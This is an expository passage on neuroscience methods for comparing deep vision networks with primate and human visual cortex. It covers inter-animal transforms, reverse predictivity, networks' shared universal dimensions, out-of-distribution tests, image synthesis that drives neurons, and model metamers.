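The last standard is the most useful for judging maps between brains and networks, because it can show that a map is too loose or too strict. A very flexible map might predict one animal's IT almost as well from another animal's V4 as from its IT, so a good score would not show which area a network resembles. One-to-one matching is too strict, since it would fail even between two monkeys. Thobani, Sagastuy-Brena and colleagues (2025) point out in *Model-brain comparison using inter-animal transforms* that people can differ by up to a factor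 of two in their number of neocortical neurons.

### The inter-animal transform class

Thobani and colleagues propose basing the strictness of the map on comparisons between animals. They define the inter-animal transform class as the smallest set of functions that maps responses between members of a species, for a given brain area, as accurately as possible, and they recommend using the same functions to compare a network with a brain. A network may therefore use a linear map if one is needed to predict one mouse from another, but it would be limited to a one-to-one pairing if that were enough for mice.

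Finding this class exactly would mean searching all possible sets of functions, which nobody can do with current data. Thobani and colleagues instead tested a handful of known maps on two criteria. The first is how accurately a map predicts one animal's responses from the same area in another. The second is specificity, which they measured with a silhouette score:

*s* = (*b* − *a*) / max(*a*, *b*)

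For the responses of one area in one animal, *a* is the average dissimilarity to the same area in other animals, and *b* is the average dissimilarity to different areas. A score near 1 means a map aligns matching areas and separates different areas.

Suppose a moderate map gives *a* = 0.2 and *b* = 0.6, so *s* is 0.67. A looser map might lower *a* to 0.15 but also lower *b* to 0.25, because it can fit the wrong areas too, and *s* would fall to 0.40. A stricter map might raise *a* to 0.7 and *b* to 0.8, giving an *s* of 0.13. Strict maps can therefore be less specific than looser ones, because they miss the resemblance between two examples of the same area.

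#### What the activation function does to a linear map

The first population was simulated. Its animals were copies of a modified AlexNet that started from different random weights and saw the training pictures in different orders. Each unit turned its weighted sum of inputs into an output using the softplus activation function, ln(1 + *e*ˣ), a smooth version of a threshold. Thobani and colleagues also added noise like that of real neurons. They then used the responses to 10,000 photographs to map each layer of one copy to the same layer of another.

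Linear regression predicted the middle layers' outputs only moderately well, but it predicted the weighted sums before the activation function very well. The copies became less similar after each activation function and more similar again in the next layer's weighted sums. Thobani and colleagues call this the zippering effect.

A hard threshold at zero shows why this happens. Suppose one network has two units with weighted sums *u* and *v*, and another has a unit with weighted sum *u* + *v*. Before the threshold, adding the first network's two values gives the other network's value exactly. Now take two pictures, one with *u* = 1 and *v* = −1, the other with *u* = 1 and *v* = 0. After the threshold, the first network's outputs are 1 and 0 for both pictures. The other network's output is 0 for the first picture and 1 for the second, so no function of the first network's outputs could predict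 it. Softplus, by contrast, compresses negative values without erasing them, so they can be recovered.

The zippering transform makes use of this:

1. Undo the activation function of the first network with ln(*e*ʸ − 1), where *y* is a unit's output. This recovers the weighted sums.
2. Apply a fitted linear map to predict the weighted sums of the second network.
3. Apply softplus to turn these into predicted outputs.

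In a real neuron, the weighted sum corresponds roughly to the total input from other neurons, and the output corresponds to the firing rate, which is all that most electrodes record. Nobody knows a real neuron's exact activation function, so Thobani and colleagues made an approximate version of the method for animals. It replaces step 1 with a power transformation that makes the distribution of responses closer to a bell curve, and uses an exponential function in step 3.

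#### Results in networks, mice and people

In the simulated animals, the exact transform predicted outputs much better than linear regression. A seven-layer network fitted to a million responses did only slightly better than the transform, so the transform was close to the limit. The transform was also more specific than linear regression, soft matching, RSA and the seven-layer network. The network overestimated the similarity between different layers, while soft matching underestimated similarity within the same layer.

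The mouse data came from 31 animals and six brain areas, with 118 visual stimuli shown 50 times each. Thobani and colleagues predicted each mouse's neural responses from the pooled neurons of the others. Soft matching predicted worst, linear regression substantially better, and the approximate zippering transform best. Soft matching was again less specific than the other two. The human data were fMRI responses to 1,000 photographs in seven visual areas. For these data, ridge regression was best on both criteria, and zippering was nearly as good. Maps with mostly zero weights, which are stricter than ridge regression but looser than soft matching, did worse. Each point in a scan pools many neurons, which may hide the effect of their activation functions.

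These results weaken the idea that linear regression is too permissive. It was about right for human scans and, if anything, slightly too restrictive for mouse neurons. But 1,000 photographs were too few to test a very flexible map in people, so a better map might still exist. The simulated animals differed only in their starting weights and the order of their training pictures, and Thobani and colleagues acknowledge that real animals may differ in other ways.

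They did not estimate the class for macaque IT. The mouse results suggest that the activation function should matter there too, because the macaque data are also spikes. However, most IT sites pool several neurons, and the main public datasets cover only two monkeys each.

Since any animal's brain responses can be predicted from any other's, Thobani and colleagues also require the mapping between a network and a brain to work in both directions. In the human data, predicting the brain from the network barely separated the candidates, including the four networks that Khosla and Williams had tested. Predicting the networks from the brain separated them more clearly than soft matching did. Networks scored higher on this test if their training rewards nearby units for responding alike, as neighboring neurons in visual cortex tend to do. The human data don't show whether predicting networks from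 the brain would also separate them in macaque IT.

### When a loose measure implies a strict one

Yamins and Nayebi (2026), in *Contravariance Theory*, argue that the choice of map may matter less than it seems. They prove that, under certain conditions, two networks whose layers are related by a linear map must also match unit by unit. The proof, like the zippering effect, relies on the activation function acting on each unit separately. If two networks are linearly related in one layer but mix their units differently, the activation function should break the linear relation in the next layer. If they are still linearly related there, their units must already have matched in the earlier layer.

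The theorem covers only units that the task uses. A second theorem extends the match from a network's last layer back to the earlier ones, but only for networks without redundant units. Yamins and Nayebi note that this assumption still needs testing in brains. IT may well have redundant neurons, because Majaj and colleagues' estimates imply that a small fraction of its output neurons would be enough to match human accuracy on their tests.

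Even under these conditions, RSA and CKA could give different results from regression. If one network contains ten copies of a unit and another contains only one, the copies make that unit's signal count for more in every comparison between pictures. Regression can correct for this by giving each copy a smaller weight. Yamins and Nayebi therefore predict that ridge scores will track behavior better than RSA or CKA scores among networks that perform a hard task well. *Evaluating Representational Similarity Measures from the Lens of Functional Correspondence* found the reverse. Yamins and Nayebi attribute this to the many networks in that study that had random filters and performed poorly, but they haven't yet tested the explanation.

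### Matching a brain as well as another brain does

A score also needs a standard for success. In *Brain-Model Evaluations Need the NeuroAI Turing Test*, Jenelle Feather and colleagues propose that a model should be indistinguishable from another member of the species. For a whole brain, this includes behavior. For an area such as IT, the test of the internal responses works as follows:

1. Choose a similarity measure and calculate it for every pair of animals, with a correction for noise.
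2. Calculate it between the model and each animal.
3. Use a statistical test to compare the two sets of results. The model passes if the test finds no significant difference and the model is not systematically further from the animals than they are from one another.

By this standard, networks already do well on IT. Feather and colleagues report that predictions of the Majaj recordings reach about 90 percent of the agreement between animals. The best network of 2018 reached about 67 percent of a different ceiling, the maximum correlation estimated from repeated showings. The networks and fitting procedures differ, but much of the gap probably comes from the choice of ceiling. Feather and colleagues conclude that this benchmark leaves little room for improvement and that the field needs new ones. Models fall much further short in other areas, such as the monkey's dorsomedial frontal cortex.

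One objection is that the test is too lenient, because with few neurons, few pictures or noisy recordings, two animals will seem to agree poorly and many models will pass. Feather and colleagues accept that measured agreement is only a lower bound on the true agreement, but regard this as a flaw in the data. They recommend measuring how agreement grows with more neurons, pictures and repeats, and using the result to plan better experiments. They add that a model might agree with the animals better than they agree with each other for a more interesting reason, by resembling the average brain more closely than any individual does.

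That answers the objection in principle, but not for the existing data. Failing to find a difference counts as passing the test, and small samples make differences hard to find. The Majaj data come from two monkeys, which form a single pair, so it is hardly possible to compare statistically with the spread between animals.

Others might find the test impossibly strict, especially for abilities that individuals use in different ways. Feather and colleagues reply that models have largely met the standard in several areas, including the first 200 milliseconds of the response in macaque visual cortex. They suggest handling large differences between individuals with measures that pick out what the individuals have in common.

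They also address the worry that researchers will simply optimize for the test. They respond that the test isn't tied to one similarity measure, so each choice of measure creates a different test. But a model can then pass one version and fail another, so a claim that it "passes" means little without the name of the measure.

Höfling, Tangemann and colleagues (2026), in *Only Brains Align with Brains*, compared 47 vision models with fMRI scans of ten people who had watched more than 1,000 three-second videos. With linear regression, the best models matched or exceeded the agreement between two people in almost every visual area, but with RSA they showed no sign of reaching that limit. The agreement between people was also substantially higher when the average of nine people, instead of a single person, was compared with the tenth.

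Höfling and colleagues also required a model to reproduce how each brain area relates to the others. They measured how well each area in one person's brain matched every area in another's, which gives each area a characteristic profile. V1, for example, should match V1 best and later areas less well. These profiles were very similar across people, but no model reproduced them as well as another brain did. Models with nearly equal scores for an area often had quite different profiles, and the V-JEPA 2 video models, which had the highest overall scores, were among the worst at reproducing the profiles. With linear regression, they matched V1 and higher areas about equally well. Such a model is useful for predicting V1, but it lacks the features that distinguish V1 from later areas.

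## Predicting the network from the brain

Neural predictivity can show that a network contains the features that drive IT sites. It cannot show that the network lacks other features, because the regression simply ignores them. In the earlier example with four pictures, network A had two units, *f*₁ and *f*₂, and an IT site responded as their sum, (2, 0, 0, −2). Suppose network C has the same two units and a third, *f*₃ = (1, −1, −1, 1), which could indicate whether the background is light or dark. Ridge regression gives the third unit a weight of

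(sum of *f*₃ × response) / (sum of *f*₃² + *λ*) = (2 + 0 + 0 − 2) / (4 + *λ*) = 0

for any penalty *λ*. C therefore makes the same predictions as A and gets the same perfect correlation, although a third of its units carry a signal that the site lacks. A thousand more units like *f*₃ would not change this. In real recordings, chance correlations give such units small weights that slightly worsen the predictions, but the score still doesn't show how many of them a network has.

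Researchers can find network units that neural responses don't predict by running the regression in reverse, from the brain to the network. Thobani and colleagues call for maps in both directions because any animal's responses can be predicted from any other's. Muzellec and Kar made the reverse prediction a separate measure.

### How reverse predictivity works

Reverse predictivity is how well recorded responses predict the activations of a network's units. Let *Y* be the table of IT responses, with one row per picture and one column per site, and let *u* be the column of one unit's activations for the same pictures. The model is

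*u* = *Yv* + *ε*

where *v* holds one weight per site. As in the forward direction, researchers fit the weights on some of the pictures and score the predictions on the rest. They repeat this for every unit in the layer and average the explained variance.

Suppose the four-picture experiment also has a second IT site that responds as *f*₁ − *f*₂. Half the sum of the two sites' responses gives *f*₁ exactly, and half the difference gives *f*₂, but no weighted sum gives *f*₃. Reverse predictivity is therefore 100 percent for network A and 67 percent for network C, the average of 100, 100 and 0.

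When neural recordings are used to predict a network's activations, the noise is in the predictors instead of the target, because the activations don't vary between repeats. Brain-Score's reverse benchmark therefore takes its ceiling from the split-half reliability of the recording sites. This ceiling is approximate, because a weighted sum of many sites averages out some of their noise and can be more reliable than a typical site. In S4b1n3's test run on the Majaj recordings, the ceiling was 0.88 and AlexNet scored about 0.10. It is unclear from the description of the run whether these figures are for IT or V4.

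### Good in one direction, poor in the other

Muzellec and Kar (2025) introduced the measure in *Reverse Predictivity*, a preprint posted in August 2025. *Nature Machine Intelligence* published the study in March 2026. The researchers used 1,320 photographs and realistic synthetic images of ten objects: five animals, two vehicles, a chair, an apple and a face. According to York University's *Rethinking brain-like artificial intelligence* (2026), they added 300 images of the same objects in other styles, such as outlines, drawings and artistic variations.

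An earlier conference version, Muzellec and Kar's *Beyond One-Way Mapping* (2025), gives more detail about the recordings. They recorded from 288 IT sites in two macaques while the animals told objects apart in 45 tasks, one for each pair of objects. Unlike the monkeys in the Majaj experiment, these animals had to use what they saw. The networks included AlexNet, Inception-v3, a version of ResNet-50 and a vision transformer.

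Networks with high forward predictivity explained about 50 percent of the variance in IT responses, but many of their units could not be predicted from IT. This imbalance appeared in all four architectures. It also appears in the Majaj recordings, where Kostousov and colleagues measured a reverse predictivity of 12 percent before adding their training penalty.

Muzellec and Kar predicted each monkey's IT from the other's and got similar results in both directions. They conclude that the imbalance between networks and monkeys reflects a real difference in representation, and that the networks contain dimensions that IT lacks.

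### Are there enough recording sites?

The main objection is that a few hundred sites cannot be expected to predict thousands of units. In the four-picture example, an experimenter might have found only the site that responds as *f*₁ + *f*₂. That site explains half the variance of each feature, so network A would have a reverse predictivity of only 50 percent, although it has no feature that the brain lacks.

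The difficulty of predicting a layer depends on how many independent patterns it contains, since weighted sums of 288 sites can reproduce at most 288 of them. The number of units does not matter in itself, because each unit gets its own regression. Ten thousand units that all combine the same 100 patterns are no harder to predict than 100 units.

This limit is fairly generous. In the layers that predict IT best, the variance of the *i*th principal component falls roughly as 1/*i*. If a layer has 1,000 such components and its units have equal variance, the largest 288 components contain about 83 percent of the variance, and the largest 168 about 76 percent. The number of sites alone therefore doesn't force reverse predictivity down to 12 percent. But these percentages assume noise-free sites that cover exactly the largest components, so the practical limit is lower.

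A few hundred sites might also cover most of what IT represents. Lehky, Kiani and colleagues (2014) estimated the number of independent dimensions in the responses of anterior IT to photographs of objects. Their estimate grew with the number of neurons and pictures, so they extrapolated to unlimited numbers of both and got about 93. If that is right, recording thousands more sites would mostly measure the same dimensions with less noise. But such estimates depend on the pictures and the method, and this one covers only anterior IT.

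The comparison between monkeys is limited evidence against the objection. Both monkeys contribute a few hundred noisy sites, so predictions in the two directions should score similarly even if having too few sites lowers both scores. A network, however, predicts a monkey's sites from thousands of noise-free features, while the network must be predicted from only those few hundred noisy sites. This could make the scores unequal even if the network and the monkey represented images in the same way.

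How well one monkey's IT predicts another's is more informative than whether the prediction works equally well in both directions. If a set of recording sites predicts another monkey's IT well but a network's units badly, there are enough sites to predict a target that resembles IT, so the units probably differ from IT. In *Inter-individual Variability in Primate Inferior Temporal Cortex Representations*, Kar and DiCarlo (2025) measured prediction between monkeys in eight animals that saw 640 images. Linear regression from one monkey's IT explained about 60 percent of the variance in another's, even after they extrapolated to correct for limited sampling.

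We should therefore expect a network to reach about 60 percent in reverse, not 100. The 12 percent from the Majaj recordings is far below that, and sampling seems unlikely to explain the whole gap. But the two figures come from different recordings, and only the 60 percent includes an extrapolation to more sites.

The choice of sites and units may also contribute to the imbalance. Kostousov and colleagues kept only the sites with a reliability above 0.7, but averaged reverse predictivity over all units of the layer. They also counted each filter at each position in the picture as a separate unit. Some of these units may hardly respond to the objects in the experiment, and others may depend on details at one position that IT neurons, which tolerate changes in position, do not track. Both kinds of unit would lower the average.

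Two further checks would help measure the effect of sampling. Researchers could plot reverse predictivity against the number of sites to see whether it levels off well below the value for another monkey. They could also draw 288 units from one network, add noise like that of the recordings, and use them to predict the units of another network. The project's code already supports predictions from one network to another, according to *Software & Code*. If 288 noisy units predicted the second network well, the low scores from IT would be much harder to attribute to sampling.

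### Common and unique units

Muzellec and Kar call the units that IT predicts well "common" and those it predicts poorly "unique". These terms describe the two ends of a continuous range, and researchers choose the cutoffs. In their conference version, Muzellec and Kar compared the best-predicted 10 percent of units with the worst-predicted 10 percent, while Kostousov and colleagues used 20 percent at each end.

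They checked the division with centered kernel alignment (CKA), which fits no weights. The best-predicted units had a higher CKA with IT than the whole layer did, and the worst-predicted units had a lower one. The regression had therefore not just found combinations of sites that happened to fit certain units.

Muzellec and Kar found that the best-predicted units also matched the behavior of people and monkeys better than the worst-predicted units did, and this held for different object categories. According to the PyPI documentation for *Reverse Predictivity*, the method is to train a classifier on a group of units, measure its accuracy on each image, and compare that with the accuracy of people or monkeys on the same images. The human data came from 80 people who performed the object discriminations, and their average results for individual images were highly reliable (0.89).

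The same pattern appeared within the monkey brain. IT neurons whose responses could be predicted well from another monkey's IT were also better at predicting human behavior. Features shared across individual monkeys or networks therefore seem to matter more for recognizing objects than features peculiar to one individual.

The link with behavior is not entirely independent evidence. Majaj and colleagues showed that weighted sums of IT responses reproduce the pattern of human performance, so a unit that closely follows such a sum will probably reproduce it too. A unit that barely responds to the ten objects would be both hard to predict from IT and useless for telling the objects apart, even if it is important for other pictures.

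Muzellec says in York University's announcement that the networks rely on components that the brain does not appear to use. The regression shows that these components exist, but not that the network's decisions depend on them. Researchers could test this by switching off the unique units and measuring how much the network's accuracy falls. A sharp fall would mean that the network recognizes objects partly by means that IT lacks, while little change would mean that the unique units are mostly unnecessary for recognizing objects.

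### What changes the gap

Muzellec and Kar name three influences on reverse predictivity: the dimensionality of the features, the training objective and adversarial robustness.

A layer with more dimensions gives the forward regression more features to choose from, but it also contains more patterns for the IT sites to reproduce. *Reverse Predictivity at CIAN Postdoctoral Seminar*, the abstract of a later talk on this work, reports that increasing a network's capacity improved forward predictivity and reduced reverse predictivity. This helps explain why the training penalty of Kostousov and colleagues, which lowered the layer's effective dimensionality, raised its reverse predictivity. Among the common units, reverse predictivity rose to 45 percent and forward predictivity, which is usually the higher of the two, fell to 37 percent.

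According to the talk abstract, optimizing a network for a single task raised forward predictivity and lowered reverse predictivity, as greater capacity did. The imbalance is also particularly large in networks trained by contrastive learning, which teaches a network, without labels, to give similar features to two altered versions of the same photograph. Kostousov and colleagues therefore chose such a network for their experiment.

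Training on several tasks may avoid the trade-off. In *Distinct contributions of memorability and object recognition to the representational goals*, Ziaee, Ahuja and colleagues studied networks trained both to recognize objects and to predict how likely people are to remember an image. IT carries information about both. The talk abstract cites this work as evidence that networks with several behaviorally meaningful objectives can improve in both directions. This suggests that networks trained only to recognize objects lack some of what IT represents, and that adding it need not add more features that IT lacks.

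Adversarial robustness plausibly matters because ordinary networks respond to tiny pixel patterns that people don't notice. If IT doesn't respond to these patterns either, it won't predict the network units that depend on them, and training a network not to respond to them should leave fewer such units. Forward predictivity would not reveal this improvement, which may be one reason robust networks have shown no consistent advantage on the usual scores.

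### One index for both directions

To rank networks by both measures at once, Muzellec and Kar use the harmonic mean, as Kostousov and colleagues report:

bidirectional index = 2*FR* / (*F* + *R*)

where *F* is the forward and *R* the reverse explained variance. A network with *F* = 0.50 and *R* = 0.20 has an index of 2 × 0.50 × 0.20 / 0.70 = 0.29. The ordinary average would be 0.35.

The index penalizes imbalance between forward and reverse predictivity. A network with 0.35 in both directions would have an index of 0.35, while one with the same average but unequal values would have a lower index. The index is also never more than twice the lower value, so a network with a reverse predictivity of 0.10 could not reach 0.20 even with perfect forward predictivity.

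The index depends mostly on the lower of the two values, so it has the same problems as reverse predictivity. If *R* is too low because there are too few sites, the index will also be too low, and differences between networks will depend mostly on *R*. Discarding features can also raise a network's index, even when some of those features help to predict IT. The two separate values are therefore more informative than the index. For reference, the index between two monkeys would be about 0.60 if each explained 60 percent of the variance in the other.

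### Features that many networks share

A different way to separate a network's brain-like features from its peculiarities is to compare it with other networks. Mahner and colleagues did this with 162 vision networks in a study first released in May 2026. No brain data went into deciding which features counted as shared:

1. They showed each network the 22,248 THINGS photographs and calculated how similar its features were for every pair of photographs.
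2. They broke each network's table of similarities down into 50 dimensions. Each dimension gives every photograph a value of zero or more, so one dimension might have high values for food and another for red objects.
3. For each pair of networks, they matched the 50 dimensions one to one and measured the agreement of each match as the squared cosine between the two lists of values.
4. They averaged a dimension's agreement over the other 161 networks and corrected for the agreement expected by chance. The result is the dimension's universality, which is near 0 for a dimension peculiar to one network and near 1 for one found in all of them.

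The most universal dimension scored 0.54. Repeating the analysis on a single network typically gives an agreement of 0.84, so even the most widely shared dimensions vary considerably between networks. Most networks had both universal and network-specific dimensions.

People looked at the top photographs for a sample of dimensions. They could make sense of nearly all the universal dimensions, but found no clear theme in 78 percent of the least universal ones. The universal dimensions mostly grouped photographs by the kind of object shown. The networks' architecture, size and ImageNet accuracy did not explain how universal their dimensions were.

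Mahner and colleagues then used ridge regression to predict IT responses in two macaques from each network's 50 dimensions. Networks with more universal dimensions predicted IT better (*r* = 0.74). Some of this correlation could come from the 25 networks in the sample that learned narrow visual tasks, such as removing noise from pictures. Their dimensions were much less universal than average, so they would strengthen the correlation if they also predict IT badly.

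Comparing dimensions within each network avoids this problem. Mahner and colleagues divided each network's dimensions into a more universal and a less universal half, and the more universal half predicted IT significantly better. It also predicted which of three objects people would pick as the odd one out with 42 percent accuracy, compared with 37 percent for the less universal half and 33 percent for guessing. The link between universality and the biological data remained after they controlled for how strongly each network groups photographs by category, so the universal dimensions seem to capture more than category labels.

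A more direct test used nine networks that other researchers had trained further to match human similarity judgments. The extra training made eight of the nine more universal, meaning more like other networks, and also improved their predictions of IT and behavior.

### Are these the same features?

Muzellec and Kar's common units resemble the universal dimensions of Mahner and colleagues, though the two may not be equivalent. Both predict human behavior better than the rest of the network does, and in both studies the rest is a substantial part of the network. Universal dimensions contributed no more to a network's similarities between photographs than dimensions peculiar to that network did.

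A unit is common if IT predicts it, and a dimension is universal if other networks have it, so the two properties can occur separately. For example, networks trained on similar photographs could all learn to use the same background textures, and a dimension for those textures would be universal without being brain-like. Universal dimensions predict IT better on average, but there could still be exceptions like this.

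Capacity and training also seem to affect the two sets differently. Greater capacity lowers reverse predictivity, but Mahner and colleagues found almost no correlation between a network's number of parameters and its universality (*r* = 0.08). Networks trained by contrastive learning have a particularly large gap between forward and reverse predictivity. Yet their dimensions were more universal than those of other networks trained without labels, though not statistically significantly so.

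Part of this disagreement may come from the methods. Mahner and colleagues describe every network with 50 dimensions, which they calculate from similarities. Features that vary little between photographs hardly affect these similarities, so a larger network could gain thousands of weak features that IT lacks without any change in its universality. Reverse predictivity, by contrast, scores each unit separately, so a weak unit can count as much as a strong one.

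The overlap is therefore probable but unmeasured. Researchers could measure it by using IT responses to predict each of the 8,100 dimensions taken from the 162 networks, then checking whether the universal ones are the easiest to predict. The recordings that Mahner and colleagues used would be suitable, since the monkeys saw photographs from the same THINGS collection.

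## Tests with new kinds of images and tasks

Almost every score so far, forward or reverse, comes from pictures held out at random from the same set as the training pictures. The test pictures therefore share the training pictures' style, objects and colors, so testing on them can show that a model has fitted noise but not that it relies on patterns found only in that set.

Suppose an IT site responds to curved edges, and a network has one feature for curved edges, *f*₁, and another for the color brown, *f*₂. In the training pictures, all the curved objects are brown and nothing else is, so the two features have identical values and either one predicts the response equally well. Ridge regression divides the weight equally between identical features, so the prediction is about 0.5*f*₁ + 0.5*f*₂. On held-out pictures from the same set, this prediction correlates with the response at 1.00. On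 new pictures in which curvature and color vary independently and by equal amounts, the correlation drops to 0.71, and the model explains only half the variance, even though the network contains the right feature.

Tests on held-out pictures can also miss differences between layers. In *How well do models of visual cortex generalize*, Ren and Bashivan (2024) predicted V4 responses from each layer of a ResNet-50. On held-out pictures of the kind used to fit the regression, the first layer did almost as well as the best layer for many sites. On abstract patterns, which were not used in the fitting, later layers did much better than the first for many of the same sites.

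### Changing the color or contrast

*Benchmarking Out-of-Distribution Generalization Capabilities of DNN-based Encoding Models* (Madan, Xiao and colleagues, 2024) measured how much prediction accuracy falls when the test pictures differ from the training pictures in a simple way. Its dataset, MacaqueITBench, contains responses to 8,233 photographs of objects, people and animals, recorded from seven monkeys in 109 sessions. Most of the 640 electrodes were in central and anterior IT, with some in V2 and V4.

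For each session, they calculated the hue, saturation, intensity, color temperature and contrast of every photograph. They then split the photographs in three ways for each property. In the first split, they trained the model on the lower three quarters of the range and tested it on the top quarter, so a model might learn from photographs of low and medium contrast and then predict responses to high-contrast ones. In the second, they held out the bottom quarter, and in the third, a band in the middle. For comparison, they also held out a random quarter of the photographs in the usual way.

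Ridge regressions fitted to the features of eight networks, including CLIP and DINOv2, all predicted responses much less well after a shift in the images. The smallest loss was CLIP's on photographs of high color temperature, where it kept 66 percent of its usual explained variance. The largest was a vision transformer's on highly saturated photographs, where it kept 20 percent. The losses are smaller when measured by correlation, since 20 percent of the explained variance corresponds to about 45 percent of the usual correlation. Using intermediate layers did not reduce the loss.

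Madan and colleagues report in their published abstract that the ranking of the networks also changed drastically from one shift to another. The network that ranks first on randomly held-out pictures may therefore not be the best choice for a new experiment.

To test whether bigger shifts cause bigger losses, the researchers picked a photograph at random in each session and sorted the others by how much their ResNet-18 features differed from its features. They trained on photographs from the nearest 80 percent, discarded the next 10 percent to leave a gap, and tested separately on the next 5 percent and the farthest 5 percent. Predictions were worse for the nearer test group than for ordinary held-out photographs, and worse still for the farther group.

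They also proposed a measure that researchers can calculate before recording any responses to the new pictures:

distance = (1/*n*) Σⱼ minₖ [1 − cos(*tⱼ*, *sₖ*)]

Here *tⱼ* is the list of network features for the *j*th of *n* test pictures, and *sₖ* is the list for the *k*th training picture. The formula finds the most similar training picture for each test picture and averages the differences between the paired pictures. Across all the shifts in color and contrast, this distance had a rank correlation of −0.45 with prediction accuracy, better than two standard measures of the difference between datasets. A correlation of that size leaves about four fifths of the variation in ranks unexplained, though Madan and colleagues call the distance a strong predictor.

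None of the eight networks passed this test, but it is less clear whether the networks or the fitted maps caused the failures. The photographs were ordinary, so the networks had probably learned from similar ones, as Madan and colleagues acknowledge, and only the regression was applied to a new kind of image. The example of the brown curved objects shows how a regression can fail even when the network has the right feature. A useful control would be to predict one monkey's IT responses from another's across the same shifts. If those predictions stayed accurate, the losses would be evidence against the networks, whereas if they fell just as far, the likelier cause would be the limited set of pictures used to fit the maps.

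### Images designed to drive a site

A harder test uses pictures designed with the model itself. In *Neural population control via deep image synthesis* (2019), Bashivan, Kar and DiCarlo fitted a model that predicts the responses of V4 sites from a network's features, then used it to design pictures that should make a chosen site fire more than any natural picture does.

Every step from pixels to predicted response is differentiable, so a program can calculate how a small change to each pixel would change the prediction. It then adjusts the whole picture slightly and repeats:

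new picture = old picture + *η* × (gradient of the predicted response)

where *η* is a small step size. After many steps, the result is an abstract pattern that resembles no object. For a second test, the researchers changed the goal so that the program raised the predicted response of one site while keeping the predictions for its neighbors low.

The patterns made V4 sites fire 39 percent above their maximum for naturalistic pictures, according to a review by Pham, Matsui and Chikazoe (2023), *Evaluation of the Hierarchical Correspondence*. In the second test, the patterns isolated the target better than real-world pictures did at 25 of 33 sites (Science News, *An AI used art to control monkeys’ brain cells*).

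This is stronger evidence than a correlation on held-out pictures for two reasons. First, the model has to predict responses outside the range used to fit it, so interpolating between familiar pictures isn't enough. Second, the search tends to expose the model's mistakes. If the model overestimates a pattern's effect, the program will add more of that pattern, and the real neuron will fail to respond. Adversarial examples exploit such mistakes in networks, so it was far from certain that the designed pictures would work on neurons.

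However, a model only has to be roughly right about which way to change a picture to drive a site. If the program uses the model that wrongly gives half the weight to brown, and can change the picture by only a fixed total amount, it will add curvature and brownness equally. The site that responds to curved edges will then reach 71 percent of the response the correct weights would have produced. A partly wrong model can therefore still push a site beyond its natural range.

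The V4 results fit this account. The model was about 54 percent accurate at predicting responses to the synthetic pictures, compared with nearly 90 percent for natural ones (MIT News' *Putting vision models to the test*). Ren and Bashivan later analyzed recordings from the same experiment and found that a ResNet-50's predictions correlated above 0.6 with the responses at 85 percent of sites for naturalistic pictures, but at only 38 percent for synthetic ones. At another 40 percent of sites, the correlation for synthetic pictures was below 0.4. The network worked as a tool for controlling V4, even though it predicted responses to the new pictures much less accurately.

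When Ren and Bashivan also fitted the regression to the synthetic pictures, predictions improved for other synthetic pictures but hardly carried over to naturalistic ones. The network's features could account fairly well for each kind of picture separately, but the weights learned on one kind did not work for the other. Across 38 networks, accuracy on the usual tests of recognizing unfamiliar kinds of objects did not predict which networks generalized best to the synthetic pictures. Adversarially trained networks often generalized substantially better than ordinary ones, although greater robustness did not bring greater improvement.

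*Model-Guided Microstimulation Steers Primate Visual Behavior* (2025) extends the approach from V4 to IT. The researchers recorded IT responses to 4,000 computer-generated pictures and found the position on a network's simulated sheet of cortex that best matched each electrode array. They then used the network to choose which pictures to show and where in IT to stimulate with current. This tests the network more directly than showing pictures alone, because the network has to predict the effect of changing activity in IT itself.

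### Images evolved by neurons

Researchers can also use a neuron's actual firing, rather than a model of it, to guide the search for effective pictures. Wang and Ponce (2026), in *Neuronal tuning aligns dynamically with object and texture manifolds*, did this with two image generators, networks that turn a list of numbers into a picture. DeePSim mostly produces textures without coherent objects, while BigGAN produces realistic pictures of objects.

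In each round, they showed a monkey 25 to 40 pictures for 100 milliseconds each and measured how strongly one site fired. An evolutionary algorithm used these firing rates to choose new lists of numbers, and the generator turned them into the next round of pictures. The two searches ran side by side for the same site, with their pictures mixed together. The researchers counted a search as successful if firing rose significantly above its level in the first two rounds:

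| Area | Successful searches with objects | Successful searches with textures |
|---|---|---|
| V1 | 0 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| V4 | 20 of 38 | 37 of 38 |
| Posterior IT | 65 of 106 | 67 of 106 |

Textures worked much better than objects in V1 and V4, but the two worked about equally well in posterior IT. The two pictures that a site produced usually looked different overall but could share a local detail. In one pair, a curved brown surface among the textures resembled the neck of a bird in the object picture. Wang and Ponce conclude that these neurons respond to local patterns that recur across objects, not to whole objects. The evidence for shared details is statistically clear, but the effect is small. Similarity between the two kinds of picture, measured with the features of a robust ResNet-50, averaged 0.414 for pictures from the same site and 0.397 for pictures from different sites.

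The group ran the same paired searches on units in convolutional networks. Textures produced higher activations than objects in every layer they tested, including the final layer, whose units represent object categories. The networks therefore didn't reproduce the balance between textures and objects seen in posterior IT. The comparison is imperfect because it uses activation levels for the networks but search success for the monkeys. DeePSim can also reproduce a wider range of pictures than BigGAN, which gives textures an advantage. But the searches in posterior IT used the same two generators, and the advantage largely disappeared there.

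### Images that only the network treats as equal

Feather, Leclerc and colleagues (2023), in *Model metamers reveal divergent invariances between biological and artificial neural networks*, tested what networks ignore. A metamer is a stimulus that differs physically from another but produces the same response. For example, two mixtures of light with different wavelengths can look the same yellow. A model metamer is a picture that produces nearly the same activations as a photograph in one layer of a network.

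The researchers made and tested them as follows:

1. They recorded a layer's activations for a photograph, such as one of a dog.
2. They started from random noise and repeatedly adjusted its pixels to reduce the difference between its activations and those for the photograph. The network's weights stayed fixed.
3. They kept the result only if the activations matched far better than those of two random pictures, and if the network assigned the picture to the same category as the photograph.
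4. They asked people to sort the metamers into 16 categories.

In a feedforward network, every later layer receives its input from the matched layer, so the later activations also match. A linear encoding model built on any of these layers must therefore predict nearly the same IT responses to the metamer as to the photograph.

People could recognize metamers from early layers, which closely resembled the original photographs. They did worse with metamers from later layers and were near chance with those from the last layers, many of which looked like noise. This happened in all five standard networks of the first experiment, three of which ranked first, second and fourth on Brain-Score's neural benchmarks at the time. It also happened in five networks trained on larger datasets and in networks trained without labels. Training a network to rely less on texture did not make its metamers easier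 to recognize.

All the networks failed in their late layers, including those with high neural scores. Across 26 networks, the IT score correlated only modestly with how well people recognized the metamers, and the correlation was not significant after correction for multiple comparisons. Measurement noise does not explain the modest correlation, because both measures were reliable enough to allow a correlation of up to 0.92.

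Adversarial training of networks made their metamers much easier for people to recognize, though never as easy as natural photographs. This kind of training also improved predictions for synthetic pictures in Ren and Bashivan's study. In both cases, whether a network had received the training mattered more than how robust it was. Training networks with random disturbances of the same size did not make their metamers easier to recognize, so the benefit does not come simply from training on distorted pictures.

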